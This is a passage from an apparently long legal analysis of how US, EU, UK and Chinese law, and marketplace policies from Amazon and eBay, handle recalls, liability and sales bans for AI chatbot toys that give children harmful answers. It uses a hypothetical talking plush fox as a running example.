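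Nearly all of the CPSC's work concerns fires, falls, poisons and other physical dangers. To recall the fox for what it says, the CPSC would have to show a substantial product hazard. The Act defines this as a breach of a safety rule or a product defect, where the breach or defect "creates a substantial risk of injury to the public". To judge whether a defect creates such a risk, the CPSC considers its pattern, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk.

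The advice about matches fits this definition fairly well. Under CPSC rules, a product can be defective even when it is made exactly as designed, so it would not matter that every fox runs the same settings. On the invented figures used earlier, 3,000 foxes would cause only about two burns a year, but under CPSC rules even one defective unit can justify a finding if the possible injury is serious or likely.

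Psychological harm is much harder to fit under the Act, which defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness" and does not mention emotional distress. A lawyer could argue that a diagnosed anxiety disorder is a serious illness, but a few months of nightmares would probably not qualify. A toy that talks to a child about sex, as the Kumma bear did with its testers, might not present a "risk of injury" under this definition, so the kind of conversation that has alarmed parents most is among the least likely to lead to a compulsory recall.

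In a 2018 notice on connected products, the CPSC used the word "hazardization" for a safe product becoming dangerous after someone changes its code over a network. The word also describes what happens when the maker of an AI toy switches it to a worse model after selling it. But in the same notice, the CPSC said it would not address data security and privacy as product hazards, which suggests a fairly narrow view of its job. Three senators have asked the acting chairman to deal with AI toys, but the agency does not appear to have recalled any toy because of what the toy said.

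Congress could settle the question by expanding the definition to include serious psychological harm to children. The CPSC would then need staff who could judge conversations, and courts would have to decide how far the government may regulate what a toy says. Until Congress changes the definition, a voluntary recall is the more realistic response to most harmful conversations, because a company can agree to one without anyone proving that the Act applies.

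### Repairing the fox from a server

An AI toy can be easier to recall than an ordinary one, because if the toymaker can fix the fault on its server, parents do not have to read an email, find a box or go to the post office. The Act allows repair as a remedy, and a software change is a reasonable form of repair.

A server change is harder to verify than a battery replacement. A company that replaces batteries can count the old ones that come back, but after a server change the CPSC has only the company's word unless it can inspect the instructions, filter settings and model version, or test the toy itself. If the plush fox used to give one harmful reply in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 replies in a row without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. At 20 seconds an exchange, that would take about 17 hours. Testing would be much faster if the toymaker let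 testers send written questions directly to its server.

The company could also undo the repair a month later, perhaps because the new filter made the fox dull. The five years of monthly reports in the Amazon order would suit an AI toy better than sleepwear. Each report could state which model and settings were in use, and the CPSC could buy a few foxes under another name and check them.

A shut-off is easier to verify, because a toy fox that has stopped talking can't give advice. Samsung used one in December 2016, after its Galaxy Note7 phones had caught fire. It said that owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones in the United States, and it released an update to stop the rest from charging. Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, because some customers might have no other phone to use in an emergency. Nobody needs a toy fox in an emergency, although some children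 would be upset to lose it. Parents should also get a refund, because otherwise they would be paying for the toymaker's mistake.

A marketplace cannot repair the fox or switch it off. If the toymaker has vanished but its server is still running, the model developer could close the toymaker's account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. It is doubtful that the CPSC could order the developer to do so, because the agency would have to argue that the model is a component of the toy and that the developer is therefore a manufacturer.

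That leaves the marketplace with notices and refunds. Refunding all 2,000 foxes at $39 would cost $78,000, while a 15% commission on those sales would bring in about $11,700. The marketplace could try to recover the difference from the seller, but it would probably fail if the seller had closed.

### What purchase records add

A marketplace can write to everyone who bought a dangerous product, while a shop that sells a toy for cash may not know who bought it. The marketplace can also put a warning where buyers will see it when they order something else. In its complaint, Amazon quotes the CPSC's own 2018 statement that recalls using direct notice "have proven to be the most effective".

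The records show who bought the fox, but someone else may have it now. A grandmother may have bought it for a child in another state, or the family may have sold it at a yard sale. The CPSC cited gifts and second-hand sales as its reason for requiring public notice as well as emails.

The toymaker's app can fill some of that gap, because the fox's current user has to pair it with a phone. If the toymaker cooperated, it could send a warning to every active account and tell the CPSC how many foxes were still in use. The marketplace could write to buyers whose foxes were inactive, some of which might be stored for a younger sibling.

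The marketplace has the same purchase records when it only lists the product. If the Hong Kong firm had shipped the fox itself, the marketplace could have emailed the mother in Ohio just as quickly, but the CPSC probably could not have ordered the marketplace to do so.

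## What European, British and Chinese law asks of marketplaces

In the European Union, a marketplace must tell buyers about a recall whether it shipped the product or only listed it. EU law also sets deadlines for handling safety complaints, and from 9 December 2026 it can make a marketplace compensate someone hurt by a defective AI product. Britain has passed an act that lets ministers regulate marketplaces. China has held marketplaces partly responsible for unsafe goods since 2019.

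### Software and updates as part of the product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4(1)). American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive's preamble adds that software includes AI systems and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. A toy supplied there earlier stays under the 1985 rules, even if it hurts a child in 2028.

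The directive also covers the conversation software on the toymaker's server. Under Article 4(3), a digital service is a "related service" if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and Article 4(4) treats a related service as a component. The toy fox cannot talk without the server's software, so that software is legally a component of the fox.

The toymaker's lawyers could still argue that bad advice does not make a product defective. In VI v. Krone (2021), a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble keeps the rule that information is not a product. But the fox's advice about matches is generated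 by software during the conversation, so a court could find the software defective without treating the advice as a product. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the directive would do little about any AI whose output is words.

Changes after the sale can also make a company liable. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning (Article 7(2)(c)). A company can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from a related service, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates. If the toymaker switched to a cheaper model in November and the fox became dangerous, the toymaker could not defend itself by showing that the fox was safe in September. Neither could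 a company that had stored and shipped it, because Article 11(2) applies to every "economic operator", which includes fulfilment providers. In the United States, both the seller and the marketplace could use that defence.

Families also get some help with proof:

- **Harm** includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" (Article 6). A diagnosed anxiety disorder would qualify, but a few bad nights would not.
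- **Evidence** has to come from the defendant if the family's claim is plausible (Article 9). If a toymaker withholds its logs, the court presumes that the toy was defective (Article 10(2)).
- **Technical complexity** can also shift the burden. If it makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes one, and the defendant can try to rebut it (Article 10(4)).

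The evidence rule is less useful against a marketplace, which has to disclose only evidence it already has and has no record of what the fox said. The family would then depend on the rule about complexity.

### Who pays when the toymaker is in Shenzhen

Suppose a father in Zagreb buys a toy fox in January 2027, and his daughter burns her hand following its advice. Article 8 determines whom the family can sue.

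The toymaker is liable first. The model developer in California can be liable alongside it, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the fox defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the fox's design or the toymaker's instructions (Article 11(1)(f)).

Because the toymaker is outside the EU, the family can also claim against the importer or an authorised representative, a company in the EU that the toymaker has appointed in writing to act for it. If neither exists in the EU, the family can claim against the fulfilment service provider, which is a company that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching without owning the goods.

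In a fulfilled sale, that company is the marketplace. Its lack of title, which protected Amazon in Texas, makes no difference here, and the family doesn't have to show that the marketplace influenced the fox's design. The marketplace owes the same compensation as the toymaker and can then try to recover the money from the toymaker (Article 14). It cannot use its terms and conditions to limit what it owes the family (Article 15).

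In a listing-only sale, the Hong Kong firm ships the fox itself, so there may be no fulfilment provider. If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, the family can ask the Hong Kong firm, as distributor, to name such a company or its own supplier. The firm becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month (Article 8(3)). But the family would recover very little from a judgment against a firm that has closed.

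Article 8(4) extends the distributor's rule to marketplaces but adds a condition. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that the rule applies only if the platform presents the product in a way that leads the consumer to believe the platform itself supplies it. The condition comes from Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act, which also covers a seller who appears to act under the platform's authority or control.

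| Possible defendant | Listing-only fox | Fulfilled fox |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker, Article 8(1)(a) | Liable, but in Shenzhen | Liable, but in Shenzhen |
| Model developer, Article 8(1)(b) | Liable if the model itself was defective | Liable if the model itself was defective |
| Importer or authorised representative, Article 8(1)(c) | Liable, if there is one in the EU | Liable, if there is one in the EU |
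| Fulfilment provider, Article 8(1)(c) | None | The marketplace, if the EU has no importer or representative |
| Distributor, Article 8(3) | Hong Kong firm, if it names nobody within a month | Hong Kong firm, but the family rarely needs it |
| Marketplace as a platform, Article 8(4) | Liable if it looked like the supplier and names nobody within a month | Usually liable already, as fulfilment provider |

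A marketplace can avoid the condition in Article 8(4) fairly easily. The preamble to the Digital Services Act gives examples of misleading presentation, such as hiding the seller's identity until after the purchase or marketing a product under the platform's own name. A clear "sold by" line would do much to avoid both. The family's best precedent may be Louboutin v. Amazon (2022), a trade mark case. The Court of Justice reasoned that shoppers may think Amazon is selling a third party's shoes when it displays all offers in the same style, with its own logo, and stores and ships the shoes. A listing-only sale has fewer of these features.

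The fulfilled route also has a gap. The toymaker could appoint a one-person company in the EU as its authorised representative. The marketplace would then no longer be liable as the fulfilment provider, even if the representative had no money or insurance. Article 8(5) allows but does not require governments to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot collect. A better rule would keep the fulfilment provider liable until somebody ahead of it in the order of liability had paid.

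### Which countries are ready

EU governments must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by late summer. Twelve more countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of the twelve with drafts have probably finished since then.

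If the father lived in a country that missed the deadline, he could not rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges there have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. He might also be able to sue the government for losses caused by its delay.

National laws will differ in a few places even after all 27 countries finish transposing the directive. Under Article 11(1)(e), a company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will continue to exclude that defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The defence should rarely help the maker of a talking toy, since researchers have known for years that language models sometimes give harmful answers. Reed Smith notes that Denmark wants to keep its own rule for distributors, under which a distributor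 is liable unless it proves it did not make the product dangerous.

### Two working days for an order, three for a complaint

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied since December 2024 and needs no national law to take effect. Its rules for marketplaces are in Article 22, and under Article 2(1) they also cover toys, even though toys have their own safety law. The rules do not distinguish between sales that a marketplace fulfils and those it only lists.

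A marketplace must give safety authorities one electronic contact point and consumers another. It must also design its listings so that sellers can show the manufacturer's name and address, a picture, any safety warnings and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the responsible person in the EU.

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 a Croatian consumer group sends the marketplace recordings of the fox's advice. The marketplace has three working days, until Thursday, to process the notice (Article 22(8)). Processing means reaching a decision, which may be to leave the listing up. If, on the following Monday, the Croatian safety authority orders the marketplace to remove the fox, the marketplace has until Wednesday to comply (Article 22(4)). The authority can instead order it to disable access to the listing or display a warning.

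The order can also extend to identical offers of the same product, but the marketplace only has to search for the details in the order and does not have to assess each offer independently (Article 22(5)). This works well for a model of charger but badly for AI toys, because a plush rabbit may run on the same server with the same instructions as the fox, and an order that describes the fox would not cover the rabbit.

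Once the marketplace knows of a recall, it must notify every affected buyer directly and publish the recall on its site (Article 22(12)). It must also tell the authorities immediately about any dangerous product it knows it has offered and, if it has the figure, how many are still in circulation in each country. Unlike the mother in Ohio, the Croatian father would be entitled to an email even if the Hong Kong firm had posted the fox.

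But this regulation requires marketplaces to email buyers only when there is a recall or a formal safety warning, so the consumer group's letter would not be enough. Article 32 of the Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. It requires a marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product through its service to inform everyone who bought it there in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. The marketplace must tell them that the product is illegal, who sold it and how they can seek redress. An unsafe toy is illegal to sell in the EU, but a marketplace could dispute whether a few recordings prove the fox unsafe.

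### Traders, random checks and conditional immunity

The Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) regulates online intermediaries generally and has a few articles specifically for marketplaces. Article 30 requires a marketplace to collect a trader's name, address, phone number, email address, identity document and payment account details before the trader can sell to EU consumers. The trader must also promise to offer only lawful products. The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, for example by consulting official registers. Marketplaces run by small businesses are generally exempt.

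If marketplaces followed Article 30 carefully, the Croatian family would at least know whom to sue. Compliance would not stop the Hong Kong firm from closing, or give the family any information about the toymaker or the model inside the fox.

Article 31(3) requires marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check at random whether the products they offer appear in official databases of products that an authority has already identified as illegal. The General Product Safety Regulation requires them to use at least Safety Gate, the EU's public list of dangerous products. These checks don't require marketplaces to inspect or test any product, so they would find the fox only after an authority had acted against it.

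Article 6 gives marketplaces immunity for what their users post, as long as they do not know about illegal content or act quickly once they find out. Under Article 16, a notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Section 230, by contrast, usually still protects a marketplace after a warning. An EU marketplace that ignored the recordings for a month would risk losing its immunity for the listing.

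Two other articles limit what this requires. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post (Article 8), so a marketplace does not have to search millions of listings for talking toys. A company also does not lose its immunity merely because it carries out voluntary checks in good faith (Article 7), though a bad test result would still count as knowledge.

### The Coyote System ruling

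On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice made the immunity less certain for companies that use algorithms to decide what people see. Coyote System, a French driving-assistance company, passes on users' alerts about roadside checks. It had challenged a French ban on relaying some of these alerts, arguing that it only hosted its users' information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a host must neither know about the information nor control it. A company has control if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" it passes information on.

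On a broad reading, that would describe nearly every marketplace, since all of them rank their search results. Deeplinks' *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that the reasoning is not confined to navigation services and that platforms may remove lawful speech to avoid legal risk. The law firm Matheson reads the ruling more narrowly in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. It notes that the judges cited their earlier YouTube decision with approval, so basic recommendations and indexing should remain compatible with neutrality. In its view, a company loses the immunity when its algorithm goes beyond this and controls what is spread and how, in the company's own interest.

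The narrower reading fits the judgment better, and it would change less for marketplaces than for social networks. In L'Oréal v. eBay (2011), the same court had already held that eBay could lose its immunity by promoting sellers' offers or optimising their presentation. Since *Coyote System*, it is easier to argue that a marketplace can lose its immunity even if software alone does the promoting or optimising. A marketplace that sorts toy foxes by price is probably still neutral, but one that recommends the fox to people looking for birthday presents because the seller bought advertising is much closer to losing its immunity.

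The ruling interpreted the older e-Commerce Directive. It does not mention the Digital Services Act, as the Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* notes. The newer law keeps the same ideas of knowledge and control, so the judges may well apply the same reasoning to it.

If a marketplace loses the immunity, the family still needs a legal ground for its claim, such as the Product Liability Directive or national negligence law. Matheson notes that the marketplace also loses its protection from general monitoring duties. A national law could then require it to look for dangerous AI toys itself.

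In a later case, AGCOM v. Google Ireland, the Court of Justice held that Google could not claim the immunity for gambling videos on YouTube channels it had reviewed before sharing advertising revenue with their creators, because the review gave it knowledge of what the channels contained. A marketplace that studies an AI toy's documents before approving it may worry about losing the immunity too. It could argue that Google's reviews served a commercial partnership, while Article 7 protects checks for illegal products. No court has yet confirmed that this distinction would hold for a marketplace that also earns a commission on each toy it approves.

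### The case against Temu

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services (Article 34) and take effective measures to reduce them (Article 35). In May 2026 the Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. It was the second fine under the act and the largest at that point, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* (2026). The first was against the social network X.

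The European Commission fined Temu for how it assessed the risk of illegal goods on its site, not for any particular product. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence about its own site, seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal goods, and did not properly examine whether its recommendations and influencer promotions made the problem worse.

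Much of the evidence came from products that an independent testing organisation bought on Temu for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The announcement gives no exact figures. Temu said it disagreed with the decision (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

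On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix its risk assessment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform, with reliable measures of whether its precautions work, and has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Three weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* moved from the assessment to the precautions, listing ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and ineffective penalties for sellers. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) adds that Temu asks for test reports on only a very small share of products, often does not check the ones it receives, and does not prioritise toys for physical checks even though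 it classes them as high risk. These findings are preliminary, and Temu can still reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Temu case shows that EU law allows a marketplace to be fined even when no child has been injured and no defect has been proven. The case has also been slow. The Commission opened its investigation in October 2024, fined Temu 19 months later, and still has not made a final decision on the precautions. The same approach could work for AI toys if the Commission's shoppers talked to the toys as well as sending them to a laboratory. A marketplace large enough for these rules would struggle to defend a risk assessment that treated a talking toy fox like any other soft toy.

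### The AI Act and the new toy rules

The EU's two main laws on how AI toys behave are not aimed mainly at marketplaces, and the provisions that matter most for toys will not take effect for years.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has banned a few practices, including AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges. The ban would be harder to apply to a toy that occasionally gives a bad answer about matches. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required AI developers to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a four-year-old talking to a plush toy.

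Stricter rules on risk management, testing and human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI. A toy's AI is high-risk if toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy before sale and the AI is either a safety component of the toy or the toy itself (Article 6(1)). Toy law generally requires that assessment when no official technical standard covers the toy's risks. Safety components include any component whose failure would endanger someone's health, which arguably describes the fox's model. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

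The Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509) replaces a directive from 2009 and applies from 1 August 2030. Toymakers will have to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including, where relevant, the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. Each toy will need a digital product passport, an online record of its compliance that buyers and customs officers can open by scanning a code. The passport would need frequent updates to provide useful information about the model that runs a toy.

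The AI Act places its duties on AI providers, importers, distributors and businesses that use AI. A marketplace that only lists the fox is none of these, although it would be an importer or distributor if it bought and resold foxes. The toy regulation does impose light duties on marketplaces, which will have to design their sites so that sellers can display the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), safety warnings and a link to the passport.

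Both laws also affect marketplaces indirectly, because a toy that breaks either one is illegal to sell, and a well-documented notice about it can end the marketplace's immunity under the Digital Services Act. A notice can already have this effect for toys that breach Article 5 or the 2009 toy rules.

### Britain's enabling act

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which became law in July 2025, does not itself impose duties on marketplaces. Section 1 allows ministers to make regulations that reduce the risks products present, and section 2 allows them to place duties on whoever controls access to an online marketplace or its contents. Ministers could use these powers to copy the EU's two-day and three-day deadlines, or go further and require checks before products are listed.

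At the start of 2026, ministers had not yet used the act to impose duties on marketplaces. The act defines a product as a tangible item, so the plush fox qualifies. Regulations could probably cover the software that makes it work, but an app sold by itself appears to fall outside the definition.

Compensation in Britain still depends on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive. The act makes the producer, the own-brand seller and the importer strictly liable. Any other supplier becomes liable if it fails to identify one of them or its own supplier within a reasonable time. A marketplace that never owned the fox could argue that it supplied nothing. The act has no separate rule for fulfilment providers or online platforms, so a family in Leeds would have a weaker claim than one in Zagreb. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland also has to implement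 the new directive, so a family in Belfast may do better.

### Article 38 of China's E-Commerce Law

Under the first paragraph of Article 38 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, a marketplace shares full liability with the seller if it knew, or should have known, that a product did not meet safety requirements and failed to take the necessary measures. The injured person can collect the whole sum from either. "Should have known" is a stricter standard than the EU's rule on immunity, which in most cases depends on a notice or on facts that make the illegality apparent. In China, forty complaints about the same toy fox might be enough to show that a marketplace should have known it was unsafe, even if none of its staff had read them.

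The second paragraph covers products that affect consumers' life and health. If a marketplace fails to check a seller's qualifications or to meet its duty to protect consumers' safety, and a consumer is harmed as a result, it bears "corresponding" liability. Lawmakers disagreed over that word in 2018. An earlier draft would have made the marketplace fully liable alongside the seller, and a later one would have made it pay only what the seller could not. The final wording lets the courts decide the marketplace's share, so an injured consumer cannot easily predict how much it would owe. Regulators can also fine a marketplace for serious breaches of Article 38, but the maximum of 2 million yuan is small for a large company (Article 83).

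China has a simpler rule for sellers who disappear. Under Article 44 of its consumer protection law, a marketplace that cannot provide a seller's real name, address and valid contact details must compensate the consumer itself, and can then seek repayment from the seller. Unlike the EU's Article 8(4), this rule applies whether or not the listing made the marketplace look like the supplier. But a marketplace can satisfy it by handing over the details of a firm that has no money. China's E-Commerce Law applies to e-commerce within mainland China, so it would not help the families in Ohio or Zagreb, even though the toymaker is in Shenzhen.

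## Category bans and approval before listing

Most of the law discussed so far applies after a dangerous product has gone on sale. A marketplace can act sooner by banning a whole category of products or by requiring a brand or seller to get approval before listing a certain kind of product. Amazon and eBay used these methods on AI toys in late 2026, and by then California and New York had passed their own category bans.

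A category ban is easy to run because nobody has to judge individual toys. It mainly hurts companies whose toys would have passed a fair test, and the children who would have enjoyed them.

### From one plush cat to a worldwide ban

The first removals came before the coalition's letter and involved only the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for children as young as three. NBC News had tested the cat and found that it would describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to take it off their websites after NBC contacted them. Amazon, where NBC had bought the cat, did not reply and was still offering it on 17 November. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon had also pulled flagged toys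 within days.

On 23 November, more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay. They asked both companies to suspend sales of all toys with built-in AI chatbots that children under 16 were likely to use until independent tests showed the toys were safe. The tests were to cover psychological, developmental and privacy harms as well as physical ones (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*). The coalition also objected to listings that present a chatbot as a child's friend or offer "emotional growth" tracking. It argued that companies should show a toy is safe before children get it, instead of withdrawing toys one by one after someone finds harm.

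Fairplay announced on 2 December that Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that PIRG counted dozens of removals among the toys that it and NBC had identified. The removed brands included Miko, Curio, Ropet, Alilo and Contixo, though Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Giella that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". Amazon delisted the toys only in the United States and Canada.

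eBay's ban, announced on 4 December, is broader. Under the new policy, nobody may sell a toy "designed or advertised for children" on any of its sites if the toy links to a companion chatbot, according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. As worded, the rule has no exception for a maker that can prove its toy is safe, and none for used toys.

eBay's ban came eleven days after the letter. By comparison, the CPSC's recall case against Amazon has lasted more than five years. But a company can drop its own rule just as quickly, without a regulator's agreement.

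### What Amazon requires and has not disclosed

Amazon's one-sentence public rule for AI toys requires brands to get pre-approval and meet "additional safety and privacy requirements". Amazon gave that statement to PIRG and, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses*, to NBC News.

Amazon has not said publicly what the requirements are, which brands meet them, whether anyone tests a toy by talking to it, or whether a brand has to apply again when it changes the model. It is also unclear whether Amazon had ever approved the brands it removed. If it had, the approval process failed; if it hadn't, either the rule is new or the brands were selling without the approval Amazon describes as compulsory.

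Marketplaces publish more detail about ordinary goods. Amazon's *Children's bicycles* page explains how sellers submit product information for review. If sellers miss the deadline, Amazon may remove their listings, suspend their right to sell or withhold payments. On its Canadian site, eBay asks businesses for documents from a recognised testing laboratory or the manufacturer before they can list chargers that are not already approved. eBay's *Recalled items policy* allows only approved brands of smoke and carbon monoxide detectors.

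Amazon might reasonably keep its exact test questions secret, because a toymaker could block those questions and leave the rest of the toy's behaviour unchanged. But it could still publish the subjects it tests, the failure rate it accepts and the events that end an approval. A careful toymaker now does not know what standard to meet, and a parent does not know what approval means.

Amazon's statement also mentions approving brands, but not individual toys. Brand approval works fairly well for smoke detectors, because an established manufacturer has a reputation to lose and its detectors do not change after the sale. But an approved toy brand could release a new toy that runs on a cheaper model, or switch an existing one to that model after customers have bought it. Approval for AI toys should therefore cover a specific toy, model and settings, and lapse when the toymaker makes a major change.

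For some products, eBay may also require the seller to be a domestic business that ships from within the country. If that rule applied to the toy fox, the Hong Kong trading firm could not sell it there, and the family in Ohio would have a seller they could sue in an American court. That seller would have a reason to ask the toymaker about the fox's answers, though the rule itself would not improve them.

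Walmart's experience suggests some caution about rules of this kind. The company told Giella that it has controls to block AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements, yet it removed the Pixie-Paw only after a journalist called. The controls may have been new, or may have missed the toy cat. The cat may also have met the requirements, in which case they do not cover what a toy says.

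### The bans in California and New York

California's ban became law on 10 September 2026, after the state Senate approved the final version by 39 votes to none. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text. The bill extends a 2025 law on companion chatbots and was sponsored by the advocacy group Children Now, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, had described an earlier version covering toys for children under 18, but the final limit is 16.

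Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November, saying that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The table uses the Assembly's text (New York State Assembly, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*), which matches the Senate's version.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |
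| Age of the children | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| Kind of chatbot | Gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue |
| Forbidden acts | Making, selling, exchanging, possessing with intent to sell, offering to a retailer | Making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing, selling |
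| Enforcement | Private lawsuits for injunctions, damages and legal fees | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

California exempts three kinds of chatbot. The first is a bot for customer service, office work or technical help. The second is a video game character that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sex. The third is a stand-alone voice assistant, if it does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. New York also exempts customer service systems.

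Neither ban took effect in time for Christmas 2026, and neither stops families from keeping toys they already own. But both apply to any "person", so a mother in California who sells her son's used toy fox online in February 2027 would appear to break the law. Other places may follow. Giella notes a proposed three-year moratorium in Pennsylvania, and Verghese reports a bill in Congress for a national ban.

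### Whether the bans reach a marketplace

Both bans apply to a marketplace that buys toy foxes and resells them, because it is clearly a seller. It is less clear whether they apply when the marketplace only fulfills or lists a third party's sale, because neither text defines "sell".

New York's wording covers fulfilled sales fairly well. A marketplace that stores and ships the Hong Kong firm's foxes distributes them in the ordinary sense of the word and arguably holds them for sale, even if it does not own them. California's text does not use the word "distribute", but the state could argue that the marketplace possesses the foxes with intent to sell. The marketplace would reply that only the Hong Kong firm has that intent. *Bolger* and *Loomis* would help the state, since California judges treated Amazon as part of the chain of distribution in both. But those judges were developing the common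 law of liability and did not interpret this statute.

Much of the bans' wording probably doesn't cover sales in which the marketplace only lists the product. California forbids people to "expose or offer for sale or exchange to any retailer" a chatbot toy, which most naturally covers offers to shops, not listings aimed at parents. In New York, a marketplace that only lists the fox doesn't hold or ship it. In Eberhart v. Amazon (2018), a federal judge in New York held that Amazon was outside the chain of distribution for a third party's coffeemaker, though that was also a liability case. The marketplace could also invoke Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws.

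A marketplace could also break New York's ban without facing the $15,000 penalty. The penalty clause allows the attorney general to sue an "operator", defined as someone who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". That describes the toymaker. It could be read broadly to cover a shop that provides the toy, but elsewhere the text lists operators, sellers and distributors separately, which suggests that they are different. The attorney general might still be able to stop such a marketplace under an older New York law, Executive Law section 63(12), which allows lawsuits against businesses that repeatedly act illegally.

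These questions may not reach a court soon. Amazon has said it will not sell the toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. A smaller marketplace with more to lose from a ban might be more willing to test the wording in court.

### Where the category ends

AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale on Amazon after the delisting. The coalition had asked for a wider rule that included toys children were likely to use, whatever their label. This matters because sellers choose the labels. Common Sense Media found cuddly, colourful AI toys that were labelled for ages 13 and over but whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight.

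A false age label should not exempt a toy from New York's ban. The ban takes its definition of a children's toy from a federal law, under which the manufacturer's label is only one factor. Regulators also consider the packaging, the advertising, and whether consumers commonly see the product as meant for children of the relevant age. California's definition covers toys "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, so an advertisement showing a four-year-old would be good evidence in either state that the toy is covered.

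The definitions of a chatbot leave a larger gap. New York's ban relies on an existing law's definition of an "AI companion", which has three traits joined by "and" on the New York State Senate's page for that law. To be covered, a toy therefore has to retain information to personalise later conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The invented fox sends only the last few exchanges to the model. If it forgets the boy each night and never asks how he feels, it is probably legal in New York. It may also fall outside California's definition, which requires that a chatbot be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

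| Product | California | New York | eBay's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox for ages 3+ that remembers the child and asks about his feelings | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| The same fox without memory or emotional questions | Doubtful | Probably allowed | Depends on the meaning of "companion" |
| Robot friend, with memory and emotional questions, for 14-year-olds | Banned | Allowed | Probably banned |
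| Robot friend designed and marketed only for adults | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The fox's character as a phone app | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably outside the policy |

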